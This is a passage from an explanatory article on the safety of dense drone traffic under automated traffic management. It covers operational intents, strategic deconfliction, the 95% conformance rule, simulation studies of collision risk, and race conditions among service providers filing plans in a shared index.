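# Safety of dense fleets of autonomous drones under automated traffic management

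## How automated traffic management for drones works

Unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM) is the set of automated services that coordinate drones at low altitude, usually below 400 feet (about 120 metres). The European Union's version is U-space. The drones deliver groceries and parcels, inspect power lines and support police and fire crews. Many fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so nobody on the ground watches them directly, and drones from several companies may cross the same streets within the same minute. Software from competing organisations, rather than an air traffic controller, keeps them apart.

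Much of the low airspace in the United States is uncontrolled, so controllers have no duty to separate the aircraft in it. Pilots of crewed aircraft there watch for other aircraft and follow right-of-way rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. Its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management (UTM) Implementation Plan* (2023) says that such airspace also generally lacks the surveillance and radio equipment that controllers would need. Near airports, controllers separate crewed aircraft but not drones flying below 400 feet. Drone operators need permission to enter this airspace, and an automated system can grant it by checking the planned height against a map of grid squares, each with a ceiling that the FAA has set in advance.

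The number of flights is the other obstacle. According to the FAA's *UTM ConOps v2* (2020), the agency's concept of operations for this traffic, daily drone flights could reach into the millions, and the existing system cannot grow to serve them at a reasonable cost. In that system, a controller watches a display that pilots cannot see, so a pilot who wants to change speed or altitude has to ask first. Avionics reported that Parimal Kopardekar, who led NASA's early research on UTM, considered this method impractical for small drones because they have no pilot on board and will fly often, close together and in large numbers.

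### What takes the controllers' place

Operators, the companies or agencies that fly the drones and are responsible for them, share their flight plans in advance and plan around one another. Each operator keeps its drones inside the airspace it has declared. It also remains responsible for staying clear of other aircraft, terrain and bad weather, even if it buys every supporting service from somebody else.

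A service provider is an organisation that runs UTM software. It passes flight plans between operators, checks each new plan against those already declared, tracks the flights and sends warnings. Several providers can cover the same town, and they find each other's flights through a shared index called the Discovery and Synchronization Service. An operator may also act as its own provider, so a delivery company can run the software that coordinates its drones with a rival's. Officials call this arrangement federated. The FAA explains on its web page *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* that the word means cooperative and does not refer to the federal government.

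The regulator writes the rules, publishes closures and restrictions, decides which providers may offer which services, and can obtain data on any flight, but it does not direct the traffic. In the United States, the FAA currently admits providers through a Letter of Acceptance, which is weaker than a certificate. The FAA assesses how much a service reduces risk, and an operator can claim credit for using that service when applying for permission to fly.

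The American arrangement grew out of an agreement among companies. As late as 2023, the FAA did not necessarily expect operators to account for other drones nearby, and it acknowledged that they therefore had little immediate reason to use a service that keeps drones apart. It then asked the industry for proposals. Several companies that flew, or planned to fly, around Dallas set up technical and operational committees and agreed on shared principles, without relying on any government service. This account comes from Reinaldo Negron, head of UTM at Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, in *Scaling up drone operations*, a magazine article from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organisations.

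### One delivery, from plan to landing

Suppose a customer six kilometres from a supermarket orders groceries. The drone operator's planning software draws a route and divides it into blocks of airspace. At 20 metres per second the trip takes five minutes, so the operator might declare six one-kilometre blocks, each active for about ninety seconds. Together, these blocks form the flight's operational intent.

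Each block is a small data record. The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team's *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model* recommends that it contain an outline on the map, a floor and a ceiling in feet, the earliest time of entry, the latest time of exit, and a field for the time the block actually became free. One block for the whole five minutes would be simpler to declare, but it would close the entire route to everyone else for that time.

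The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management (UTM) Concept of Operations* (2026) gives the most detailed official description of what happens next. The operator sends its provider the intended route, along with the drone's performance, equipment and emergency plans. The provider gathers current restrictions, weather and known crewed traffic. It checks for errors, such as a height the drone cannot fly at, and confirms the operator's registration. It then compares the route with those of other drones and, if two conflict, works out an alternative with the operator. The operator receives an authorisation number if the plan is accepted, or the reasons for refusal so that it can plan again.

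Just before take-off, the operator asks the provider to activate the flight. The provider checks that no new restriction or change in weather has invalidated the plan, and sends the active blocks to the other providers. During the flight, the provider compares the drone's position with the declared blocks, which is called conformance monitoring, and alerts the operator when the drone nears an edge. If the drone leaves its blocks, the flight becomes off-nominal, and the provider warns the other providers and, where necessary, air traffic control. After the drone lands, the operator closes the intent, and the provider files the record for audits and investigations.

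American practice differs on who makes the final decision about a flight plan. Under the FAA's concept, the operator finalises its own plan and then shares it through the provider. Under the FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team's model, an operator whose plan conflicts with another may still go ahead, provided it has other means of keeping clear and everyone in the conflict is notified.

### Three layers of protection

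Declared plans are the first layer of a three-layer scheme from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation. The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team adapted the scheme to drones.

| Layer | When it acts | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deconfliction | Mostly before take-off | Plans change, or fail to go through, so that operational intents do not overlap | Service providers, working on the operators' plans |
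| Separation provision | In flight, while there is still room | The drone changes speed, height or heading after a traffic warning or a new route | The operator, often with a provider's help |
| Collision avoidance | In flight, once separation has broken down | The drone detects the other aircraft and gets out of its way | The drone's own equipment |

The second and third layers together make up tactical separation. The third layer is on the aircraft because a warning from a distant service can arrive too late, and the radio link may fail. Small drones, however, have limited capacity for weight and power, so the FAA-NASA group expected some operators to make up for a short-range sensor by subscribing to an alert service with wider coverage. This is sensible for each operator, but it makes the layers less independent. If one provider both checks the plans and sends the alerts, a single outage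 weakens two layers.

The layers also protect some pairs of aircraft better than others. Every BVLOS operator in the United States must use either human observers or FAA-evaluated detect-and-avoid equipment to avoid crewed aircraft. Between two drones, the main safeguard is strategic deconfliction. The FAA made the same distinction between detect-and-avoid and strategic deconfliction in its 2023 plan. Two delivery drones from different companies may therefore be well protected from a helicopter but much less protected from each other if one strays from its plan. Similarly, the standard British method for rating a drone flight's air risk counts only encounters with crewed aircraft.

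The reasoning behind this is that a collision between two small drones with nobody aboard endangers few people in the air. It does endanger people on the ground. That risk is small when a few drones fly over fields, but it is harder to dismiss over a suburb that several companies serve all day.

### The rules so far

BVLOS flights in the United States have so far depended on waivers and exemptions, which *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, calls a "patchwork". In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing it with a general rule, Part 108, and a companion rule, Part 146, for certifying service providers. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, by the lawyers Roberson, Inman and Yepez (2025), explains that the proposal covers flights up to 400 feet by aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including the load.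 Higher-risk flights, meaning those in controlled airspace or over populated areas, would have to meet requirements for strategic deconfliction, conformance monitoring and detect-and-avoid, according to the summary in the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station's *Distributed Multi-Hazard Monitoring System for High-Density BVLOS Operations*. The proposal would make mandatory much of what the Dallas companies do by agreement.

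The FAA missed Congress's 7 December 2026 deadline to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules, had received the text on 10 July and still had it on 8 December.

The most contested provision is about right of way. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to yield to a drone, though not, for instance, when it is taking off from or landing at an airport. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. The disagreement is over how far collision avoidance, the last layer of protection, may depend on the other aircraft's equipment. Ryan (2026) notes in *FAA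 Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

The European Union has had a binding regulation since 2021. A member state may designate a zone as U-space after assessing its risks, and every drone operator in the zone must use four services from certified providers: network identification, information on restrictions, flight authorisation and traffic information. The EU's aviation safety agency issued its first provider certificate only in 2025, to ANRA Technologies, and according to CANSO no state had designated a U-space zone by mid-2026.

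Britain is at an earlier stage. The CAA published its concept in May 2026, took comments until 28 August, and stressed that the document is not a regulation. It expects several certified providers to compete under its oversight, partly so that the country does not depend on a single supplier.

### Scale and density

A CANSO article reports that UTM supported about 500,000 flights in the United States in the first five months of 2026, or about 3,300 a day. The same article also gives a figure of about 5,000 a day from some 15 companies. Both figures can be right only if traffic was rising quickly or the two counts cover different flights. Negron also cites 100,000 flights a month in areas where operations overlap. Wing has an interest in showing that the system is ready to grow, but it is clear enough that UTM supports thousands of flights a day.

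Uber and Zipline, a drone delivery company, aim for one million deliveries a day by the end of 2029, about 200 times the current US figure. Amazon flew from 11 locations in August 2026 and wants to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. Walmart and Wing plan more than 270 sites in 2027. *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars* (Sataua, 2026) reports these targets and gives a reason to discount them. In 2013 Jeff Bezos predicted drone deliveries within four to five years, but they still make up a tiny share of Amazon's daily volume.

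How much traffic growth affects safety depends on where it happens. A company that expands to a new town adds no drones to the sky over the old one. When more drones share the same sky, the number of possible conflicts rises much faster than the number of drones. Each of N drones can meet N − 1 others, so there are N(N − 1)/2 distinct pairs. Fifty drones make 1,225 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950, about four times as many. Most pairs never come near each other, but if traffic increases evenly over a fixed area, the share that do stays roughly constant, so the number of close approaches also grows with the square of the traffic.

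More drones also mean more avoidance manoeuvres. Even if each manoeuvre is correct, together they can make flight paths less predictable and the airspace harder to fly in. The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team was concerned that this unpredictability could raise the risk of a collision with an aircraft carrying people.

An emergent failure is a failure of the whole system that appears only when its parts interact, even though each part meets its specification. Suppose twenty drones from four companies are over a suburb when the wind rises above their limits. Under the FAA's concept, an operator in this position should land safely as soon as practical, and all four companies have the same sound rule of flying to the nearest approved site. For eleven of the drones, that site is the roof of one supermarket. They arrive within a minute of each other, and two collide above it. Each drone measured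 the wind correctly, chose the right site and flew there accurately, so testing any one of them alone would have found nothing wrong, but no company's specification covered how many drones could use the roof at once.

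## Reserving airspace before take-off and staying inside it

Strategic deconfliction works only if competing companies describe their flights in the same terms. The standards body ASTM International defines those terms in its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually called F3548-21, which aviation regulators can require operators to follow. ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes mid-air collisions between drones 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many operators take part and how often flights go off-nominal.

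### From a route to a chain of timed blocks

Neighbouring blocks in an operational intent touch or overlap, so the drone can pass from one to the next without leaving its reserved airspace. A delivery drone normally has a trajectory-based intent, which is a chain of blocks along its planned path. A drone surveying a building site may have no fixed path, so its operator can reserve the airspace over the whole site for the length of the flight. ASTM calls this an area-based intent, and one flight can combine both kinds.

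On the six-kilometre grocery delivery, a drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses each one-kilometre block in 50 seconds, but the block stays active for 90 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds of padding at either end. If the blocks are 100 metres wide, the six together reserve 54 square-kilometre-seconds (area multiplied by time), against 180 for a single block that covers the whole route for five minutes. Cutting the route into twelve half-kilometre blocks would reduce this only to 39, because each block would still need 40 seconds of padding. ASTM also limits the total number of corners in an operational intent, to keep the computing manageable.

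A block's width has to allow for three errors. The path stored in the drone's computer may differ from the path the operator intended (path definition error). The autopilot may stray from the stored path (flight technical error). The drone's actual position may differ from the position its navigation system estimates (navigation system error). ASTM's example bases the block's size on the three combined, called total system error. Operators can vary the width along the route, for instance by reserving less room around a depot where they have installed extra navigation aids.

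*Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) explains that navigation error matters more for drones than for crewed aircraft because drones fly much closer together. A five-metre error hardly matters between airliners three nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) apart, but it uses up a tenth of a 50-metre gap between two drones.

Padding reservations in time allows for wind and late departures, but a long enough delay can exceed it. Suppose an unexpected headwind cuts the delivery drone's ground speed from 20 to 18 metres per second, and the drone cannot make up the time. It leaves the fourth block 22 seconds behind schedule, two seconds after that block's reservation expires. It overstays the fifth block by 8 seconds and the sixth by 13. Although the drone follows its planned line exactly, it spends 23 seconds, or 7% of the flight, outside its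 operational intent.

Operators share the finished blocks rather than the route and the drone's specifications, so only the provider that builds the blocks needs to know how accurately the drone flies. ASTM warns that if every provider had to work out blocks for every other company's aircraft, some might fall back on assumptions that suit the least capable drones. But a provider that receives a block has to trust that it is the right size.

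### Finding overlaps and deciding who gives way

Two operational intents conflict if any block in one shares a single point with any block in the other while both are active. To find flights that might conflict, a provider queries the Discovery and Synchronization Service, which stores only the approximate location of each intent. This search never misses an overlap, but it sometimes returns flights that are only nearby. The provider then fetches the exact blocks from the other providers and compares them. The method depends on every provider using the current version of every plan.

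F3548-21 covers how providers detect conflicts but deliberately leaves them free to choose how to resolve them. A provider can delay the flight, move its route or change its height. Suppose the grocery drone holds the third block of its route from 80 to 170 seconds after its take-off, and a second company's drone needs to cross that block from 150 to 240 seconds. Delaying the second drone by a little over 20 seconds removes the overlap, but it also shifts every other block in that drone's plan. One of those blocks may now overlap with a third flight, so the provider has to check the whole plan again.

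The regulator decides which flights have priority and may give precedence to emergency flights. Operators must plan lower-priority flights around higher-priority ones. The regulator also decides whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If so, the providers notify both operators of any overlap. Otherwise, the flight planned first keeps its airspace and the later one has to change. If the provider cannot find a clear route or time, it cannot accept the plan and the drone cannot take off.

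An operator that loses out on airspace gains no better claim next time. F3548-21 has no fairness requirement, although it requires providers to log data that could support one later. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management* lists fairness among the topics for the next version, along with negotiation, pre-emption and more flexible rules on permitted overlaps.

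### The 95% rule and the size of a block

F3548-21 requires operators to build their blocks so that the drone is inside an active one for at least 95% of total flight time. On a five-minute delivery, this allows 15 seconds outside, enough to fly 300 metres. Providers check compliance over many flights through a service called aggregate conformance monitoring. An operator that regularly falls short may be drawing its blocks badly or overestimating how accurately its drones fly.

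The rule limits how often a drone may be outside its blocks, but not how far outside it may go. In *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, a NASA team (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) calculated the resulting collision risk for two parallel flights in blocks that lay side by side without overlapping. They assumed that each drone's position follows a normal distribution with 95% of it inside the block. The risk was 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, or about one in 290,000. Leaving a gap of 100 feet (30 metres) between the blocks cut it to 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, almost 3,700 times lower.

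This is a small-scale emergent failure, because both drones satisfy the 95% rule and the software correctly finds no overlap, yet the pair faces thousands of times more risk than with a modest gap. How much a gap helps depends on the layout. For two flights whose paths met at an angle, a much larger gap of 500 feet cut the risk only to about a quarter. Xue and colleagues propose replacing the rule against overlaps with one that requires enough distance or time between blocks to meet the target level of safety, the highest accident rate the regulator accepts.

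Operators also need to know how wide a block must be for a given drone to stay inside it. *Evaluation of UTM Strategic Deconfliction Through End-to-End Simulation* (Egorov, Evans and colleagues, 2021), a study from Airbus and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, worked this out with the Monte Carlo method, which repeats a simulation many times with random errors and counts the outcomes. In each run, nine drones cruised at 15 metres per second, all at one height, in a square of airspace three kilometres across. Each drone flew to a random point and back. Planning software delayed take-offs until no blocks overlapped, and random errors in speed and heading then pushed the drones off their plans. The runs totalled about 18 million flight hours.

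The table gives the recommended distance from the planned path to each side of the block. The errors are standard deviations.

| Time inside the blocks | No random error | Errors of 5° and 5 m/s | Errors of 15° and 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24 m | 43 m | 92 m |
| 95% | 41 m | 48 m | 146 m |
| 99% | 81 m | 82 m | 274 m |

The last column describes a very erratic drone, whose speed error is as large as its cruising speed. Moving from 95% to 99% nearly doubles the width of its block, to about 550 metres, and so nearly doubles the airspace closed to everyone else. For a more accurate drone, the same step adds about 34 metres on each side. Heading errors generally mattered more than speed errors.

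Widening a block therefore keeps the drone inside it more often but wastes airspace. A flight with a wider block is not always safer, however. If two operators each size their blocks to meet the 95% rule exactly, the less accurate drone has the wider block and strays further into neighbouring airspace in the remaining 5%. With the same 500-foot gap, Xue and colleagues found more than twice as much risk between the largest blocks they tested as between the smallest.

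### Smaller blocks in 2026

One way to ease the trade-off is to predict the drone's path more accurately. *Leveraging UAV Autonomy for Minimum 4D Flight Authorization Volumes* (Vitale, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) does this for drones that fly themselves, which are more predictable than drones flown by people. The software simulates the drone's controls before take-off and calculates, for each second of the flight, a circle that should contain the drone with at least 95% probability. A second program then finds the smallest set of timed rectangles that covers all the circles. Each rectangle must stay active for at least 60 seconds and overlap the next by 20 seconds.

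Compared with a fixed rule that divides the flight evenly in time and reserves 300 metres around the path, the new method reserved 17.3% less airspace and time for a two-kilometre straight flight, and 25.1% less for a monitoring flight with several hovering stops. In 10,000 simulated flights along one leg of the straight route, about 0.08% of the tracks left the reserved block, and those stayed close to its edge. The block held more tracks than the 95% circles because one rectangle has to cover many circles, which leaves spare room around most of them.

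The saving could matter a good deal in crowded airspace. Vitale and colleagues cite earlier European simulations in which finer blocks nearly doubled the share of missions that received approval. They tested only two missions themselves, each flown alone, and treated wind as a new random push every second. Real wind can blow from an unexpected direction for minutes, so errors build up, as they did for the delivery drone in the headwind. A tightly fitted block leaves less room for those errors.

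### How much planning reduces collisions

Egorov and colleagues also measured how much protection the blocks give. They calculated a risk ratio by dividing the rate at which pairs of drones came too close with strategic deconfliction by the rate without it. When drones met the 95% rule, blocks extending 100 metres on each side of the path, with no padding in time, left 2.1% of the original risk. Adding 15 seconds of padding cut this to 0.2%, and also extending the blocks to 600 metres cut it to about 0.005%.

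Lower conformance weakened the protection somewhat. With 100-metre buffers and no time padding, the remaining risk was 1.0% when drones had to stay inside their blocks at least 99% of the time, and 2.5% when they had to do so at least 90% of the time. Because block size also affects the risk, Egorov and colleagues warn that a conformance rule alone cannot guarantee a given level of safety.

*Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction* (Evans, Egorov and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same team, repeated the exercise with more realistic traffic than nine drones in an empty square. One scenario spread out-and-back flights evenly over a square 25 kilometres across. The other covered five by five kilometres of Denver, using the real locations of warehouses, roads and railway lines. Half the Denver flights were deliveries from warehouses, a fifth were long inspection flights, and the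 rest were point-to-point trips or out-and-back flights such as police and hobby flying. Demand ranged from 100 flights an hour to several hundred.

When every operator took part and drones met the 95% conformance rule, strategic deconfliction cut mid-air collisions by about 99% in both scenarios, the lower end of ASTM's estimate. Raising conformance to 99%, which the team tested only in the simpler scenario, made little difference.

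The 99% figure is partly an extrapolation. Collisions, defined as two drones coming within three metres of each other horizontally, were too rare in deconflicted traffic to count reliably. The team therefore counted approaches within 42.5 metres and multiplied by 0.176, the share of such approaches that ended in collision in traffic without deconflicting. This assumes that a close approach is equally likely to end in collision in both kinds of traffic. It may not be, since two drones in neighbouring blocks can pass within 42.5 metres while both keep to their plans.

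The percentage stayed the same as traffic grew, but collisions rose steeply whether or not flights were deconflicted, so the remaining 1% amounted to more and more accidents. Evans and colleagues suggest that a regulator that limits accidents per year would eventually have to cap the number of flights.

Participation mattered much more than conformance. When only 75% of flights took part, the safety benefit shrank by 25% in the simple scenario and 41% in Denver. That left about 26% of the original collisions in the simple scenario and 42% in Denver, roughly 26 and 42 times as many as the approximately 1% that remained when every flight took part.

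Strategic deconfliction protects a pair of drones only if both take part. This example assumes, as a simplification, that flights take part at random and that any two drones are equally likely to meet. If 90% of flights take part, only 81% of pairs are protected (0.9 × 0.9). If protection prevents 99% of collisions among those pairs, about 20% of the original collisions remain, compared with 1% under full participation. Under the same simplification, a thousandfold reduction in collisions, the upper end of ASTM's estimate, would require fewer than one flight in 2,000 to stay out, even if deconfliction never failed for the others.

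By this arithmetic, the benefit should shrink by 44% at 75% participation, which is close to the 41% in Denver but well above the 25% in the simple scenario. Evans and colleagues conclude that the effect of non-participation may depend on how complex the traffic is. For a real city, the pair arithmetic seems the safer guide because it fits the more realistic scenario better.

Both studies left out weather. The second also left out restricted airspace, which can crowd flights into a few corridors. *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*, a summary from Airbus's innovation centre, Acubed, acknowledges both omissions. Airbus also supplied the simulator and the deconfliction software, and the summary promotes the simulator as a service.

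### An earlier and less favourable result

Five years before the Denver study, another Airbus team reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Effectiveness of Preflight Deconfliction in High-Density UAS Operations* (Sachs, Dienes and colleagues, 2018). The team simulated 100 to 1,000 flights an hour over an area 18.5 kilometres square, about the size of Frankfurt, using four traffic patterns, one of them modelled on the population of Shenzhen. The aircraft were ten metres across, closer in size to air taxis than to delivery drones, and had to stay 500 feet (152 metres) apart.

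The team tested two tools that acted a few seconds before departure. A route planner steered each new flight sideways around flights already planned, and a filing service rejected any plan that still conflicted. Together they reduced losses of separation by about 61% compared with unmanaged traffic, after allowing for the smaller number of flights. In the busier scenarios, the tools achieved this by keeping more than half the flights on the ground.

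Even at 100 flights an hour with both tools running, aircraft came within a quarter of the required distance roughly once every 14 flight hours. European and American authorities report 5 to 10 comparable events per million flight hours in existing aviation. Sachs and colleagues concluded that simple preflight rules could not make dense airspace safe without additional tools, such as separate heights, one-way corridors and rerouting in flight.

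Differences between the planners explain much of the gap between 61% and 99%. The 2018 planner could not delay a flight or change its height, and it had no information about the other aircraft's heading, so it sometimes turned a new flight across the other's path. In the later studies, the software could hold a flight on the ground for as long as necessary, so it could always find a plan without overlaps. The studies also measured different outcomes, and losing 152 metres of separation is far more common than colliding.

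The later results do not remove the drawback that the 2018 team found, because flights that would have been refused are delayed instead. For an operator delivering hot food, a long delay may be as bad as a refusal. Egorov and colleagues left the effect on efficiency to future work.

### Watching for flights that leave their blocks

These results all describe flights that broadly follow their plans, while conformance monitoring deals with flights that do not. The provider treats a drone as in breach if it reports a position outside its blocks or if its position reports are missing for too long. Where radio signals cannot get through, for example inside a tunnel or an electricity pylon, the operator can use another approved method, such as having a person watch the drone.

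ASTM classes a flight outside its blocks as Nonconforming. Its provider adds temporary blocks showing where the drone might go and notifies the providers of nearby flights, which can also ask for the drone's position. Providers have to plan new flights around the temporary blocks. If these blocks overlap a flight already in the air, that flight's operator decides what to do. The Nonconforming flight returns to normal once the drone is back inside a conflict-free plan.

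A flight that has left its reserved airspace becomes Contingent if it does not recover within a set time, or if the operator knows that it cannot. It then stays Contingent until it ends. The temporary blocks of airspace marked for it may be small if the drone is following a known emergency route. If the operator has lost control, the provider may have to mark the drone's whole remaining range. A drone that can still fly three kilometres in any direction could be anywhere within 28 square kilometres, an area larger than the whole Denver area in the simulation. The warning would be accurate, but every flight in that area would have to respond to it.

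Avoiding a collision can also make a flight off-nominal. A drone that swerves out of its block and cannot find a clear new plan may have to become Contingent, which creates temporary blocks for its neighbours to deal with. F3548-21 leaves in-flight avoidance to other standards.

Live monitoring is optional under F3548-21, so a provider can offer strategic deconfliction and the long-run check of the 95% rule without it. This raises the question of when planning alone is enough.

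### When planning alone misses the safety target

*Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula with three inputs: the share of flights that go off-nominal (q), the number of flights per hour (m), and the collision risk per flight hour without any deconfliction (P₀). In this model, an off-nominal flight makes all its later blocks wrong, so it resembles a Contingent flight more than the brief excursions the 95% rule allows.

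On average a flight goes wrong halfway through, so about half its blocks become invalid. The team therefore puts the chance that a flight's blocks are invalid at q/2. Deconfliction protects a pair of flights only if both have valid blocks, and the chance of that is (1 − q/2)². There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m flights, and the team counts deconfliction as effective only if every pair is protected. The remaining collision risk is then:

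R = P₀ × [1 − (1 − q/2)^(m(m − 1))]

Setting R to the target level of safety, T, and solving for q gives the largest acceptable share of off-nominal flights:

q ≤ 2 × [1 − (1 − T/P₀)^(1/(m(m − 1)))]

When the target is far below the original risk, this is close to 2T divided by P₀m(m − 1). Doubling the traffic therefore cuts the acceptable share to about a quarter, even if P₀ stays the same. The next table applies the formula to the team's target of one collision in 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷) and the three original risk levels it considered.

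| Flights per hour | P₀ = 10⁻⁶ (sparse traffic) | P₀ = 10⁻⁴ | P₀ = 10⁻² (dense traffic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 flight in 430 | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 4.5 million |
| 50 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 120 million |
| 100 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500 million |

If off-nominal flights are more common than this, planning alone does not meet the target and live monitoring is also needed. The paper's conclusion gives a limit of 10⁻⁸, or one flight in 100 million, for 50 flights an hour. This matches the dense case in the table but not the middle case, the paper's main example.

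The model optimistically assumes that flights with valid blocks never collide, that monitoring updates a stray flight's blocks instantly, and that other aircraft then avoid that flight instantly and without fail. The same team's earlier work showed that the first assumption holds only if there are gaps between blocks.

The formula is very pessimistic in another respect. When one drone among 50 strays, the model withdraws protection from all 1,225 pairs, although the stray belongs to only 49 of them. If only the pairs containing a stray drone lost protection, the share of unprotected pairs would be about q, as a simplification, and the remaining risk would be P₀ × q. In the middle case the limit would then be one flight in 1,000 at any traffic level, about 1,200 times looser than the table's figure for 50 flights an hour. In practice the limit would still tighten as traffic grew, because P₀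 rises when more drones share the sky, but it would do so more slowly. The direction of NASA's result is therefore more reliable than its exact thresholds.

The thresholds also depend on which harm the regulator counts. The team repeated the calculation for injuries to people on the ground, assuming that two colliding drones weighing two pounds (0.9 kilograms) each would scatter dangerous fragments over at most 72 square metres. This gives about 0.003 injuries per collision over countryside and 72 over a crowd with one person per square metre. With P₀ at 10⁻⁴ and a target of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per flight hour, only flights over dense crowds needed more than strategic deconfliction.

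This is weaker support for planning than it seems. Outside the crowds, the target was met however many flights went off-nominal, so it would have been met with no deconfliction at all. The target also allows 766 injuries a year at 10,000 flights an hour for 14 hours a day. A tighter target of about 10 injuries a year required limits on off-nominal flights even over the countryside.

NASA has also tested monitoring in simulation. Kuo, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of Conformance Monitoring for Situational Awareness in UTM Operations*, mixed ordinary flights with Contingent ones at different traffic densities and found that strategic deconfliction with monitoring was safer than strategic deconfliction alone.

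How much monitoring helps in practice depends on the delay, which the formula ignores. If two drones fly towards each other, each at 20 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 400 metres in ten seconds. In that time the stray drone's provider has to notice the breach, draw the temporary blocks and send them to the other company's provider, and the other drone still needs time to turn.

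## Keeping one shared picture among several providers

Strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring both require every provider to use the same current set of plans, but no single company or agency holds all the plans. Each provider stores its own customers' plans, and the shared index, the Discovery and Synchronization Service (DSS), only points to them.

### An index without flight plans

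The DSS entry for an operational intent gives the start and end times, the approximate area, the provider that manages the flight and an address where other providers can request the full plan. The approximate area is a set of squares on a map grid. A provider can also subscribe to an area, and other providers then have to send it any new or changed plan for that area.

InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization* describes this design as a way to share information while protecting the privacy of operators and their customers. InterUSS is the open-source project behind the most prominent version of the DSS. Wing, Uber and the software company AirMap first proposed it, and the Linux Foundation now governs it.

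Several organisations run the index together, each with its own copy. The copies act as one database, so a provider gets the same answer from any of them. Rios (2024) explains in *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*, a short NASA paper, that this arrangement makes the service more robust and means nobody has to "pick a winner" to host it.

Rios wrote the paper because people in the same meeting often meant different things by "multiple DSSs". Running several copies of one index is normal, but making two separate indexes work together is much more error-prone. Rios compares the second case to two prisoners in different cells who play chess by calling out their moves, each tracking the game on their own board.

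### Version numbers and restarts

Every plan has a version number, which changes whenever the plan does. Once a provider finds no overlap between its plan and nearby plans, it files its plan in the index with the version numbers of the plans it checked.

The index checks that list. If a number is missing or out of date, the provider has worked from old information, so the index rejects the filing and returns the entries the provider missed. The provider then has to fetch those plans and repeat its comparison.

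The index never compares the plans themselves. The conformance tests published by InterUSS include a plan that overlaps two others, and the index must accept it as long as the list of version numbers is complete. A complete list shows that a provider had the latest plans, but not that it compared them correctly. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* addresses this by requiring a provider that offers conflict detection to submit a report from an accepted set of automated tests.

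Some researchers want to keep the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can alter. *Permissioned Blockchain in Advanced Air Mobility* (Nunes, Melo and colleagues, 2025) compared one with the InterUSS index. At 30 filings a second, one in ten of the blockchain's responses took more than 15 seconds, while nine in ten of the index's responses came within one second. The team suggests using a ledger for audits and the index for live coordination.

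The filing procedure uses a coarse grid to keep searches quick. It rejects outdated filings so that two rivals cannot take the same airspace without having seen each other's plans. It uses version numbers instead of a lock, which would reserve an area for one provider during its check. If that provider crashed or had a slow connection, everybody else would have to wait, and somebody would need the authority to break the lock.

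Together, however, the rules create a race. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes one between two plans that do not conflict with each other. The events below follow that account, but the times are illustrative.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Operator 1 submits plan A. Provider 1 queries the index and starts comparing A with the plans nearby. |
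| 0.3 | Operator 2 submits plan B, which shares a grid square with A but does not overlap it. Provider 2 starts its own comparison. |
| 1.0 | Provider 2 finishes first and files B. The index accepts it. |
| 1.2 | Provider 1 files A. The index rejects it because the list lacks B's version number. |
| 1.3 | Provider 1 requests plan B and starts again. |
| 2.5 | Provider 1 files A a second time. It succeeds unless a third plan has arrived in the meantime. |

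Plan A was submitted first and never overlapped plan B, yet it took more than twice as long as it would have alone. The coarse grid contributes to this because a provider has to account for nearby plans even when they don't overlap its own.

The delay grows quickly when many plans arrive for the same area. Suppose 40 arrive at once, all near one another, and every check takes one second. Each second, one plan gets through and the rest have to restart, so the last plan waits 40 seconds and the providers carry out 820 checks (40 + 39 + … + 1) to accept all 40. If each plan may have only five attempts, five plans get through and 35 fail, even if none of the 40 overlap.

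This is the worst case, since real plans arrive at slightly different moments and spread over several areas. However they arrive, though, the index can accept at most one plan per area in the time a check takes, because a check succeeds only if it begins after the last nearby plan was filed. A provider can queue its own customers' plans to avoid needless restarts, but it shares no queue with rival providers.

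### Forty plans in thirty seconds

Jessen measured the effect in a virtual test environment that contains working versions of the providers' software, the index and the network between them. The scenario has two providers and 40 flights planned for later. All 40 then have to replan because of a new restriction, as might happen when police close airspace before an official visit.

If a drone in the air can no longer keep to its operational intent, perhaps because the wind is stronger than forecast or it left late, its operator has 60 seconds to get a new plan accepted. Otherwise, the flight becomes Contingent and may have to end early.

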